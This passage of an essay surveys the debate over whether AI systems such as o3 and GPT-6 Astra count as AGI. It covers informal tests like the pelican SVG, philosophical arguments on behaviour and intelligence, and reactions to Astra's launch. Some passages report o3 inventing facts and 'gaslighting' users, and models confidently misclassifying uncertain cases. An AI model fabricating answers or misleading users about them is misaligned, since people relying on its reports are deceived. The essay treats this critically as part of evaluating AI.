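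This adds a date to Cowen's question, which improves it because expectations from 2022 can't rise as the models get better. We still have to guess what people would have said then. They might have called the system intelligent after an hour and changed their minds after a month.

Some regular users were less happy. In April, Willison (2026) quoted a practitioner who complained that AI agents were already too human, in that they lacked stringency, patience and focus and drifted towards the familiar when a task was awkward. Both accounts may be accurate, since a system can do remarkable work one day and lose track of a task the next, but neither writer counted how often each happened. Experiments have found that users can misjudge even how much a tool speeds up their own work.

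### The pelican test

Judging by use has another advantage over a published benchmark because a company can't easily train a model on questions it doesn't know. A user who keeps a private list of questions and changes it from time to time should get a result less inflated by such training.

The best-known informal test, which began as something of a joke, is Willison's request that each new model "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". An SVG is a picture written as code, so a model that works in text must use numbers to position the beak, the wheels and the pedals. In *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, Willison explained that he had counted 30 significant releases in six months and found the usual scores and leaderboards increasingly unsatisfying. Few readers can picture the difference between 70% and 75% on a benchmark, but a drawing at least lets people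 see what went wrong, such as a bicycle frame that doesn't reach its wheels.

The prompt is now famous, so companies could train for it. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, Willison (2025) replied that they would get caught. If a model drew an excellent pelican on a bicycle, he would ask for other creatures on other vehicles, and it would be obvious if those drawings were much worse.

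Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, ran this check properly. He combined eight animals with six vehicles, gave each of the 48 prompts to seven models three times, and had another model rate the 1,008 pictures from 1 to 5. Pelicans on bicycles came 42nd of the 48 combinations. Pelicans and bicycles are both hard to draw, so the low rank alone doesn't rule out that companies optimised for this prompt. Castillo therefore adjusted for the difficulty of each combination and looked for any model that still did unusually well on pelicans on bicycles. He found no statistically significant boost, but his estimates were uncertain by about 0.6 points either way, so he could have missed a small one.

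Castillo also explains that his method can't detect whether a company trained its model to draw animals on vehicles in general, or to write better SVGs. Either kind of training would improve the model's results on all 48 prompts, making it look the same as a model that was simply good. He says that some companies, including Google, openly train for SVGs. Anyone's private questions have the same weakness. Changing the details guards against a model that has learned the answer to one question, but doesn't help much if its developers trained it on that whole type of question.

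Even when models haven't been specially trained to draw it, the pelican is a poor guide to general ability. In *Qwen3.6‑35B‑A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican than Claude Opus*, Willison (2026) found that a 21-gigabyte model from Alibaba, running on his own computer, beat Anthropic's flagship of the time at the task. In November Willison (2026) tried Meta's Muse Ember at six levels of reasoning. More reasoning did not reliably improve the picture, and the results were about as good as those from Muse Wonder, which costs 40 times as much. He calls the test "deeply unscientific". A set of varied questions like Cowen's would probably be a better guide than a single drawing, but how much better depends on which questions the user thinks of.

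### The case against Cowen's verdict

Gary Marcus replied to Cowen within a day in *OpenAI’s o3 and Tyler Cowen’s Misguided AGI Fantasy*. He criticizes Cowen's character at length, which doesn't bear on whether o3 was AGI, but his main objection is that Cowen offered no argument. Cowen did invite readers to try o3 themselves, which is reasonable when you claim to have seen something. But the invitation doesn't help once people have tried it and still disagree. Mollick used o3 the same week and was just as impressed, but concluded that he didn't know whether it was AGI.

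Marcus also complains that Cowen ignored existing definitions of AGI, including the classic one, on which AGI can do anything cognitive that a human can. This objection is strong because Cowen admitted that quite simple questions could trick o3, which means that o3 isn't AGI under the classic definition. Cowen must have been using another standard, probably one that lets great strength on most topics make up for odd failures on a few. Such a standard may be defensible, but saying "I know it when I see it" hides the fact that he chose it.

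Cowen also never said why o3 qualified and earlier models did not, and he needed a reason because he proposed a particular day for AGI's arrival. If he had said only that AGI had arrived at some point, he could have answered that vague concepts have no sharp boundary, since we can tell that a man is bald without knowing which hair made the difference. Mollick considered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released shortly before o3, to be as "smart" as o3 but less able to use tools and carry out long tasks. If the ability to act made the difference, a test that consists of asking questions was poorly suited to detecting it.

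People found errors in o3 on the first day. Marcus reports that Colin Fraser, a frequent critic of language models, tested it on adding fairly large whole numbers and found that it was right about 87% of the time. This failure may not matter much in practice, since o3 could use a calculator, as people do. Transluce, a company that studies how models reason, published many examples of o3 making things up and, in Marcus's word, "gaslighting" the user. This is a more serious problem for Cowen's method, because someone who judges a system by its answers to hard questions will have trouble noticing when an answer is invented.

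Mollick's own example of a failure is a changed riddle. In the original, a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon refuses to operate on the injured boy because "that boy is my son". The answer is that the surgeon is his mother. The changed version leaves out the father, and the surgeon says, "I can operate on this boy!" This leaves no puzzle to solve, but o3 still answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother, apparently because the original was so common in its training data. Several readers who commented on One Useful Thing, Mollick's newsletter, said they had also taken the change for a typing error, and one added that o3 corrected its answer on a second attempt. The mistake is therefore closer to a human one than it first appears, though a careful person would at least have asked whether the wording was right.

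Mollick proposed the name "Jagged AGI" for systems like o3 and Gemini 2.5, which he considered superhuman in enough areas to change how people work and live, but so unreliable in others that it often takes human expertise to find out where they can be trusted. The phrase describes the systems well, but it is less clear that they are a kind of AGI, because "general" might mean having no such weaknesses. When a reader raised a similar complaint, Mollick answered that today's AI could have a serious impact whatever we call it. Another reader replied that the locomotive had a serious impact too, implying that impact alone doesn't make a system AGI.

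Jaggedness also limits what a user can learn from asking many questions. A system that fails one question in ten has about a 4% chance of getting 30 random questions right in a row (0.9^30), so 30 correct answers in a row are decent evidence that it fails less often than that. But this holds only for questions like the ones the user asked. An economist who enjoys novels and paintings may never ask for a long sum, and would then learn nothing about the system's ability to do sums, even from 3,000 good answers.

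Others doubted that AGI could arrive on a particular day. In correspondence that a blogger named Milan published, Andrew Conner imagined people in the 19th century waiting for an "artificial general machine". Machines soon dug holes far better than people, but most clothes manufacturing still depends on human hands. No date marks when machines overtook us at mechanical work in general, and Conner expects the same of AI. He accepts that AI could become better than nearly everyone at nearly everything, but thinks we might not notice the day it does.

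A commenter on the same page wanted tests that could prove Cowen wrong. One was a Turing test with no time limit and judges who know the weaknesses of language models. Another was to replace a journalist, a research assistant or a paralegal with a system that gets no more supervision than the person did. Both tests still rely on people judging a system by using it, but unlike in Cowen's method, the judges look for failures and everyone knows beforehand what would count as one.

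### What Cowen conceded

In his second post, Cowen did not mind if readers preferred not to call o3 AGI, and he accepted that it made mistakes, but he still claimed that it beat people on a vast array of topics. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that he did not say he had been wrong to call it AGI. It warns that anyone who has predicted AGI by a certain year can avoid admitting a mistake by declaring that year's best model to be AGI. The post expresses hope that ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 will counter this by continuing to remind people how far away AGI is, but GPT-6 Astra has since done very well on both.

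Cowen seems to have returned to the term "AGI" by July 2025. TBPN's *Tyler Cowen* (2025), a digest of an interview, reports that he said AGI already existed "by the original definition". It is hard to tell which definition he meant. Gubrud's, the earliest, required a system that could take the place of people in running a factory or piloting an airplane, and o3 could do neither.

Cowen had also said from the start that AGI, however one defines it, would not be much of a social event, because people would take a long time to use it properly. He didn't expect securities prices to move significantly. He may well be right, but this prediction makes his verdict harder to check, because a lack of visible economic change can't count against it.

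The claim Cowen kept, about o3's performance, is easier to test than the one he gave up. Researchers could give o3's answers and experts' answers to people who know the subject, without saying which is which, much as GDPval does with finished work. If o3 won on most topics, Cowen would be right about its performance, and people could still disagree about whether to call it AGI. New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025) appeared on the day of the second post. Its writer believed Cowen that o3's performance was spectacular, allowing for some enthusiasm, and did not care about the label either. He had expected people to understand how language models work before they built AGI, and he still wanted to know how o3 performed so well.

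## Whether intelligent behaviour is enough

Someone who reads o3's answers may still want to know, as New Savanna's writer did, how it produced them. Some philosophers think this matters more than the answers. In their view, two systems could give identical answers to every question even if only one of them were intelligent. If they are right, neither benchmark scores nor years of daily use can settle whether a system is AGI.

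*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, defends the opposite view in full. In it, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields range from philosophy to machine learning, answer yes, based on what large language models (LLMs) can do.

### From human behaviour to machine intelligence

Johnson, writing for the University of California, summarises their argument, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes its main steps. It runs roughly as follows:

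1. Humans are the model case of general intelligence. A pocket calculator lacks it, however well it calculates.
2. No exact threshold separates the two, and any we chose would be arbitrary. We don't need one, because we recognise clear cases without it.
3. We don't look inside other people's heads to check that they understand. We infer it from their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving.
4. We should judge machines the same way. No single test decides the matter, but evidence builds up through three levels. The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.
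5. Current LLMs meet the first two levels. Few people meet the third, so we can't require it.
6. General intelligence is the best explanation of this performance, so we should conclude that current LLMs have it.

This is a better argument than Cowen's. He asked readers to compare o3 with their own expectations, whereas Chen and colleagues say which performances count, so other people can check whether a model achieved them. Their argument also differs from a benchmark, because no single score or failure settles the question.

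Evidence builds up only if the pieces are reasonably independent. Suppose a model produces five impressive results, each twice as likely from an intelligent system as from an unintelligent one. If the results are independent, together they favour intelligence by 32 to 1 (2^5). If the model achieved all five because it was trained on a lot of similar text, together they may favour intelligence by little more than the 2 to 1 of a single result.

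The results also come from different systems. In a Turing test, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The mathematical olympiad result, which a reader cites in *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, came from an enhanced version of Google's Gemini. Combining these results is fair when judging the technology as a whole, but AGI means one system with broad ability. A newer model could perhaps do both. If so, Chen and colleagues could repair the argument by testing that model at every level.

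### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block defined psychologism as the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. He defended this view by working out in detail Shannon and McCarthy's earlier objection about stored replies.

Suppose programmers write out every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side sounds like an ordinary, sensible person, and store them all in a machine. A judge types a remark. The machine finds a stored conversation that opens with that remark and types the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines so far, and so on until the hour is up. The machine could pass any one-hour Turing test, although it only looks up lines in a table and any intelligence in its replies is the programmers'.

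Nobody could build this machine. If the judge makes 30 remarks and chooses each from only 1,000 possibilities, the table has to cover 10^90 conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, who used the table against Chen and colleagues in a comment on Daily Nous, accepts this but calls it irrelevant, because a table of any size would show that good answers don't guarantee intelligence.

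Maudlin is right about the logic, but Chen and colleagues don't need a guarantee. An inference to the best explanation can be sound even if another explanation is conceivable, and we can rule out Block's table as an explanation for real models. The Alibaba model that drew Willison's pelican takes up 21 gigabytes, so it can't have stored more than a tiny fraction of the conversations it could have. It must work out most of its replies in some other way. Block's argument doesn't establish whether that way is intelligent. He thought the table showed that some internal structures don't produce intelligence, but he didn't conclude that only one does.

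Maudlin adds that LLMs prove an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being larger than the universe. But this assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami tried to defend behaviour as the test of intelligence. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, he agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence, but argues that we can tell this from its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner workings. He compares it to a man who woos a woman with romantic lines that a friend whispers to him. The comparison is apt, but it is hard to see how she could discover the friend from the lines alone, without learning where they came from.

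### Knowing how a thing was made

Maudlin has a stronger objection to step 4, which treats behaviour as equally good evidence in people and machines. He compares relying on behaviour to judging by sight whether a piece of fruit was grown. A quick look is usually enough in a grocery store, but not if we learn that many people have been making imitation fruit and that the piece in front of us may be an imitation.

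Suppose real fruit always looks right and 90% of fakes do too. In a shop where one fruit in 1,000 is fake, a fruit that looks right has a 99.9% chance of being real. In a shop where half the fruit is fake, the chance is only 53%, so looking right is much weaker evidence there.

When a person talks sensibly, we know they have a human brain, and we usually know they aren't reading the answers from a phone. An LLM was trained on an enormous amount of writing by intelligent people, so copying is a serious alternative explanation for its answers. Maudlin would give more credit to an alien, even one made of silicon, because it would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did. One could add that the alien would have had no human answers to copy.

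This also answers Chen and colleagues' complaint that we credit individual people with general intelligence "on the basis of much weaker evidence". We have good reason to do so. Human abilities tend to go together, so a conversation with a person is also evidence of many abilities that the conversation doesn't test.

The fruit example also suggests how a machine could earn the same credit. If we cut the fruit open and only 1% of fakes pass this closer inspection, an item that passes in the second shop has a 99% chance of being real. The equivalent for an LLM is a task it could not have solved by copying. Doing well at an unfamiliar game is therefore better evidence than doing well on a law exam, provided the developers haven't trained the model on very similar games.

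Maudlin would not accept even this. When another commenter asked whether he could ever call a system intelligent by its performance alone if it worked very differently from us, he answered "of course not" and cited the look-up table again. But the table only shows that performance can't give us certainty, and we aren't certain about fruit or other people either.

### Whether a known mechanism rules out intelligence

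In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and LLMs as two equally mysterious black boxes. We don't fully understand how human minds work, and our concept of intelligence comes from them. LLMs are machines that engineers designed to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Vannacci thinks this mechanism is enough to explain their behaviour, so we don't need to add intelligence to the explanation.

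Yet a complete mechanical explanation of a system doesn't rule out other true descriptions of it. A calculator's circuits fully explain its output, and we still correctly say that it adds. Vannacci would accept that a system has AGI only if its known mechanism could not fully explain its behaviour. No ordinary computer program could meet this condition, although he says that AGI is possible in principle. By the same rule, people would stop being intelligent once neuroscientists had fully explained the brain. If Vannacci replied that people count anyway because the concept comes from them, he would be excluding LLMs for not being human, and their mechanism would be irrelevant.

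"Predicting the next token" also describes the task that developers first train a model on, and explains little about how the model performs it. Bergen, one of the four authors, told Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how LLMs' abilities emerged. But Cameron Buckner, commenting on Daily Nous, points to experiments in which researchers alter a model's internal activity to find out what causes its output. He thinks they can responsibly identify processing that resembles an algorithm. Anyone who believes mechanism matters should want more of these experiments, which are much easier to do on a model than on a living brain.

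Another objection is that the argument is circular. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, argues that companies build LLMs to produce the signs of intelligence, and that Chen and colleagues then count those signs as evidence. This objection seriously weakens the evidence at the Turing-test level, since a model trained on human writing will tend to sound human whether or not it thinks.

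The objection is weaker at the expert level. Salvaggio accepts that code either runs or doesn't, and that a machine that behaves "as if it can code" is hard to distinguish from one that codes. The same is true of proofs. His objection is stronger for tasks such as consoling a lonely person, where the user may feel better for a while but become more isolated.

### A body, goals and quick learning

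Chen and colleagues use the usual definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Critics object that an LLM has no body. Chen and colleagues reply that requiring a body reflects an anthropocentric bias. They argue that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence.

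On Daily Nous, Daniel Story calls this "shifty". The definition is itself anthropocentric because it consists of what humans can do, and Story counts motor control among human cognitive abilities. The alien might therefore be intelligent without meeting Chen and colleagues' definition of AGI.

They could answer that "cognitive" excludes control of the body, or that "almost all" allows for a few gaps. Either answer would make the argument consistent, but they would then be choosing the list of tasks, and the verdict depends on that choice. Their example of the octopus, which can control its eight arms independently, doesn't help, because a definition based on human tasks doesn't require abilities that humans lack.

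Will Conner, another commenter, argues that the case for a body never depended on the body being human. The idea is that a generally intelligent system must receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it, as Hawking did all his life. An AI agent that runs a program, reads the error message and tries again seems to do some of this without a body. But Tan and Jaiswal argue in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* that a system needs a body both to achieve AGI and to demonstrate it convincingly.

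Chen and colleagues concede that LLMs don't form independent goals, and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that gives accurate answers only when asked. A reader of Leiter Reports replies that in a new, open-ended situation nobody has specified the task, so a general intelligence has to decide for itself what is worth doing. The Oracle supposedly had purposes of its own and only chose to wait for questions. Another reader says that the lack of goals is probably a product choice, because companies want predictable models. That may explain why LLMs lack goals, but it doesn't show that a system without goals is general.

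The reply about learning is less convincing. LLMs need far more examples than children do. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took one year. They do play equally well, but most of us would suspect that the second had more talent for chess. Chollet would say that a measure of intelligence should capture this difference.

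The legal philosopher Brian Leiter, who runs the blog, says that law professors have found that LLMs decide cases more like law students than like judges. Judges sometimes rely on political or economic considerations that they leave out of the written opinions from which models learn. A reader asks whether this makes the models unintelligent or merely ignorant. It seems closer to ignorance, since a clever person who had read only the opinions would make the same mistake. But an employer who wanted to predict a court's decision would still need another way to do it.

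### How models judged news outlets

LLMs sometimes invent facts and state them confidently. Chen and colleagues reply that people also confidently assert false memories. A commenter on Daily Nous argues that a philosophy professor can usually say roughly where her answers are weakest, and that one could check this against her actual mistakes. He thinks an LLM's errors, by contrast, are unpredictable.

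Critics of the *Nature* comment make a similar distinction central to their case. *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus's response in *Nature*, argues that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, for example, psychologists trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people from those without. The pigeons could then sort photographs they had never seen, but this did not show that they could reason flexibly about anything else.

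Their main evidence about LLMs comes from *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), which Quattrociocchi co-wrote. The study compared six LLMs' judgements of news outlets with expert ratings and with the judgements of human evaluators who followed the same structured procedure. An early version describes a sample of 2,302 outlets, with expert ratings of reliability and political orientation from NewsGuard and Media Bias Fact Check.

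The models often matched the experts' verdicts, but Loru and colleagues concluded that the models may rely on word associations and statistical expectations instead of reasoning about context or applying standards. The researchers use the term "epistemia" for the illusion of knowledge that arises when an answer sounds plausible and nobody has verified it.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe the result more strongly. In their account, human evaluators often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement when the evidence about an outlet was mixed. The models tended to classify the same outlets confidently, even when explicitly told that the evidence was uncertain.

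If this is right, it is a serious fault, because a reader needs to know when a judgement is a guess. However, the fault is in the models' behaviour, so a test that scored confidence as well as verdicts would detect it without researchers having to look inside the models. The study therefore supports the case for better behavioural tests more than the claim that behaviour isn't enough. It also covers only one kind of judgement, and two human editors can reach the same verdict for different reasons without either being unintelligent.

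### Limits that changed during 2026

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that current systems do not meet the standards for AGI even if we judge them by behaviour. They say that these systems generalise unreliably to new situations, struggle with long tasks, lack persistent goals, and depend on people to set, check and correct their work.

The claim that models fail in new situations is the most out of date. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 contradict it as a general claim, though models may still fail outside games with fixed rules. The claim about long tasks is only partly out of date, since on Huxiu's figures Astra can finish very long jobs, but not reliably.

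The claim that models need human checking has held up better, as Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work showed. None of these results shows whether models have persistent goals.

The economic evidence was weaker from the start. Quattrociocchi and colleagues claim that systems can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical occupation, but the research they cite is from 2023 and predates the models in dispute. They also cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. Slow adoption could keep the gain that small even if the systems were very capable.

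It was right to be cautious about early reports that AI had solved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A reader of Leiter Reports quotes a paper on several such solutions. According to the paper, people had already solved some of the problems that AI was said to have solved first, and the right expert could easily have answered any of the open questions the paper covers. These points apply to those early results, not to what later models can prove.

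### Who moved the goalposts

Enthusiasts say that sceptics raise the standard whenever a machine meets it. Mindplex's *Turing’s Ghost in the Machine* (2026) gives the usual history. When machines mastered chess, critics called their play mere calculation, and when LLMs wrote poetry and passed law exams, critics called them "stochastic parrots", meaning that they only recombine text from their training data. Noema's *AI Is Evolving* suggests that AGI may already be here and that "we just keep shifting the goalposts".

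Sceptics sometimes had good reason to change the test, as with chess, once machines could play it well but do little else. The charge that they keep changing the test also treats different people as one group, since someone who dismisses law exams today may never have thought that chess was a good test. The charge is fairer against a sceptic who demands perfect reliability or revolutionary discoveries only after machines have met every easier standard, because most people would fail those tests too.

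Quattrociocchi and colleagues make the opposite charge, that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments and that Chen and colleagues weakened it to success on benchmarks. This is partly unfair, because the *Nature* comment also counts conversation and practical reasoning. The history is also less clear-cut than they suggest, since Gubrud's definition, the earliest, already resembled the economic ones they call a redefinition. They also appeal to Legg and Hutter, whose formula measures only the reward an agent earns, not how its mind works.

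Still, the charge points to a weakness in the replies by Chen and colleagues. They argue separately that general intelligence doesn't require a body, independent goals or efficient learning. Each reply relies on a case in which one of these is missing or limited but intelligence remains, such as Hawking or the slow chess master. But Hawking had goals of his own, and the chess master learned from far fewer examples than an LLM needs. We know of no person who lacks all three, so we can't judge from our experience of people whether a system lacking all three would be generally intelligent.

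A computer-vision engineer in the discussion on Leiter Reports admits that AI has already done things he would have assumed required human intelligence when he entered the field. He finds the arguments that LLMs are not intelligent very unconvincing, but he won't say they are intelligent either, because he thinks "intelligence" is an incoherent concept.

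## Whether AGI is a useful term at all

If the engineer is right that "intelligence" is an incoherent concept, nobody can usefully ask whether a machine has general intelligence. Many people doubt the value of the term "AGI" without going that far. They accept that AI systems differ enormously in what they can do, but think "AGI" is a poor word for describing the differences.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC in August 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term", according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026). More recently, he told a podcast that it was "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). OpenAI still has the term in its Charter, and its president used it to introduce GPT-6 Astra.

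### The case for dropping the term

The AI researcher Yann LeCun objects to the word "general". He has argued for years that human intelligence is specialised, so a machine that matched it wouldn't be general either. He is right that people are bad at many things, such as multiplying large numbers in their heads, but a name can be useful without being literally accurate. A general hospital doesn't treat every disease, but the name still distinguishes it from an eye clinic.

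The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AGI is not a milestone. In their view, AI's effects on the world depend on how people adopt it, so no level of ability marks a point at which those effects suddenly change. A company's announcement that it had built AGI would therefore give businesses and governments little reason to do anything differently. Even if they are right about AI's effects, "AGI" could still be a good description of what a system can do, but people would have much less reason to care when it arrives.

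*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that definitions of AGI depend on values that often go unstated. The paper calls intelligence a thick concept, which means that the word both describes and evaluates. "Healthy" is also a thick concept, because it describes the state of someone's body and implies that the state is good. A doctor who decides where healthy blood pressure ends must therefore have some view about which risks matter. Similarly, people call behaviour intelligent partly because they think it is worth having. AGI is also a technology that companies want to build, and whether it is worth building depends on what people value.

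Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find these choices in most of the well-known definitions. OpenAI's Charter prioritizes work that people pay for. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed testing whether a system can turn $100,000 into $1 million over several months, a test that a brilliant nurse would fail. The DeepMind researchers who proposed the levels of AGI said at first that they only wanted a common language for comparing models, but they then left out physical tasks, which look no harder to test than mental ones, and argued for including things that people value but can't easily measure.

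One way to avoid these choices is to define AGI by a test, much as the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence in 1923 as "what the tests test". If everyone accepted the same test, they would agree about which systems were AGI, but their old disagreements would return as arguments about why passing it matters.

None of this shows that we should stop using the word "AGI". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't regard the values as a flaw. They want people to state them openly, and want people outside a few companies to have a say in them too. The comparison with health also helps the defenders of "AGI", because doctors use "healthy" all the time, agree about most patients, and can say which measurement they mean when they disagree.

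### Essentially contested concepts

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested" concepts, which sensible people go on disputing even when they agree on the facts. His examples included art and democracy. Two people can watch the same election and disagree about whether the country is a democracy because one cares most about majority rule and the other about protecting minorities, and neither is misusing the word.

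Gallie set out seven conditions for such a concept, and AGI meets the first five fairly well:

- The word credits something with a valued achievement. Even people who fear AGI think of it as one.
- The achievement has several parts. AGI involves breadth, skill, autonomy and learning.
- People can reasonably rank those parts differently. Chollet puts learning first, and OpenAI's Charter puts paid work first.
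- The concept can change in ways that nobody could have predicted. AGI lost its connection with the physical world when robots proved hard to build.
- Each side knows that others dispute its use of the word, and defends its own use against theirs.

The sixth condition is that all sides trace the concept back to an example whose authority they accept. AGI has no agreed example. The nearest is a human being. Hendrycks and colleagues start from humans, but Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't mention humans. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (June 2026), which also compares AGI with Gallie's concepts, leaves open whether the two sides share an example.

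Gallie's last condition is that competition between rival uses helps sustain or improve the original achievement. Rival schools of painting, for example, may all paint better because they compete. Arguments about AGI have produced better tests, but it is less clear that they have produced better AI systems.

AGI also differs from democracy in that its definitions mostly don't conflict. Majority rule and the protection of minorities can conflict, so a country may have to give up some of one to get more of the other. But a single AI system could meet nearly all the definitions of AGI and end most of the argument. The dispute may therefore be due more to the current stage of AI development than to the concept itself.

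### What people said about Astra

Astra's launch is a good test of whether the dispute is only about a word, because everyone was discussing the same model and could see the same published scores.

At the press briefing, Greg Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to a report in The New Stack quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). In an interview with the newsletter Stratechery, he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." His reasons included Astra's ability to operate a computer, often at superhuman speed, and its score on ARC-AGI-3.

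Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, distinguishes the historical claim "we are in the AGI era" from the claim "we measured AGI and Astra passed". The first smartphone began the smartphone era even though it lacked most features of today's phones. Brockman's remarks at the briefing can fairly be read as a historical claim, but that makes them almost impossible to check now, because people can only judge whether an era has begun some years later.

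Three days later Jensen Huang posted that AGI had arrived. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". The first complaint is correct. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) also found that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Huang also has a financial interest in the claim, because his company sells the chips that such systems run on.

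Marcus was more generous about the model itself. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), published on launch day, called it pretty impressive and said multiple reports suggested a genuine advance. He was pleased that it built symbolic models of the games it played, an approach he had recommended for nearly a decade. His main question was how robust this ability was, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He described all of this as very tentative.

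Marcus also mentioned ten tasks from a bet he made with the policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024. As far as he knew, no AI had done any of them. Forrester accuses him of moving the goalposts, because he helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues but then turned to these tasks, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. The accusation is only partly fair, because Marcus chose the tasks before that definition appeared and long before Astra existed. But someone with two standards can always cite the one that a new model fails, so it would help if he said which one a system must meet to count as AGI.

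ARC Prize, whose benchmark gave Astra its most famous score, declined to call it AGI. Toby Walsh, the chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, does not believe that Astra is AGI because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. Her reason supports only suspending judgement, since without a stable definition nobody can show that Astra isn't AGI either.

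Outside testing found less progress than the launch suggested. Live Science reports that Astra scored 61 on an index of general reasoning from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did worse than Sol on tests of customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. The index score depends on which tests its makers include, so an unchanged score doesn't rule out the gain on ARC-AGI-3, but it does show that Astra wasn't better at everything.

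Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that OpenAI had changed some published figures after the launch. OpenAI lowered Astra's reported hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2.0%, then changed it back. Fortune noticed that an early draft of the announcement gave the ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, not 99.9%. Both scores are genuine and come from different levels of reasoning effort, and OpenAI seems to have switched to the better one.

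Researchers who had used the term for decades were divided too. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived when machines mastered language, years before Astra. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, he distinguishes generality from skill. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, he argues, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Joscha Bach, another pioneer of the field, replies that a truly intelligent system wouldn't have to read the whole internet first. Ben Goertzel, who helped to give AGI its name, has used Astra and says it lacks a creative spark and only does faster what he could do himself.

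### Astra under each definition

The table compares Astra with the main proposed definitions and standards. "Not established" means there is some relevant evidence, but not enough for a verdict.

| Definition or standard | Evidence needed | What is known of Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud (1997) | It can replace people in industrial and military work, such as running a mine | Strong results at a computer, none in such jobs | Not measured |
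| Turing's imitation game | Interrogators do no better at spotting it than at telling a man from a woman | Results only for earlier GPT models | Not measured |
| Legg and Hutter | Reward across every computable environment | Nobody can calculate the score, and it has no pass mark | Cannot be measured |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks in ten domains | No known score; GPT-5 scored 57% | Not measured |
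| DeepMind's levels and profiles | Comparison with a sample of people over a wide range of tasks | No known result from the full procedure | Not measured |
| ARC Prize | It can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently | Nearly perfect on ARC-AGI-3 in one of two harnesses | Not established |
| OpenAI's Charter | It outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Mixed scores on samples of office work | Not established |
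| METR | It does nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including projects that take months | Epoch AI would have rejected its work or sent it back | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Adequate conversation and expert-level problem-solving | They thought earlier models had already shown both | Probably yes |
| Judgement by use | Experienced users recognise it as AGI | Brockman does, Goertzel doesn't | Depends on the user |
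| Views that look beyond behaviour | The right kind of internal process | Marcus says that little is known about how it works | Not measured |

The evidence for the Charter's row is limited. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a whole workflow. But OpenAI did not publish a result on GDPval, its own benchmark of paid work, and EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) still reported none at the end of October. Artificial Analysis ran its own version of GDPval, and Astra ranked well below GPT-5.6 Sol.

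Astra should also not be credited with what OpenAI's other models can do. Within days of the launch, the company announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations for moving fluids. AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model produced the proof, and that Astra formalised and checked it.

People who argued about Astra shared most of the published facts, but many of the definitions require facts that nobody had collected. For those definitions, missing evidence prevents a verdict, not the word "AGI". Someone could collect some of that evidence next week by giving Astra the ten-domain test.

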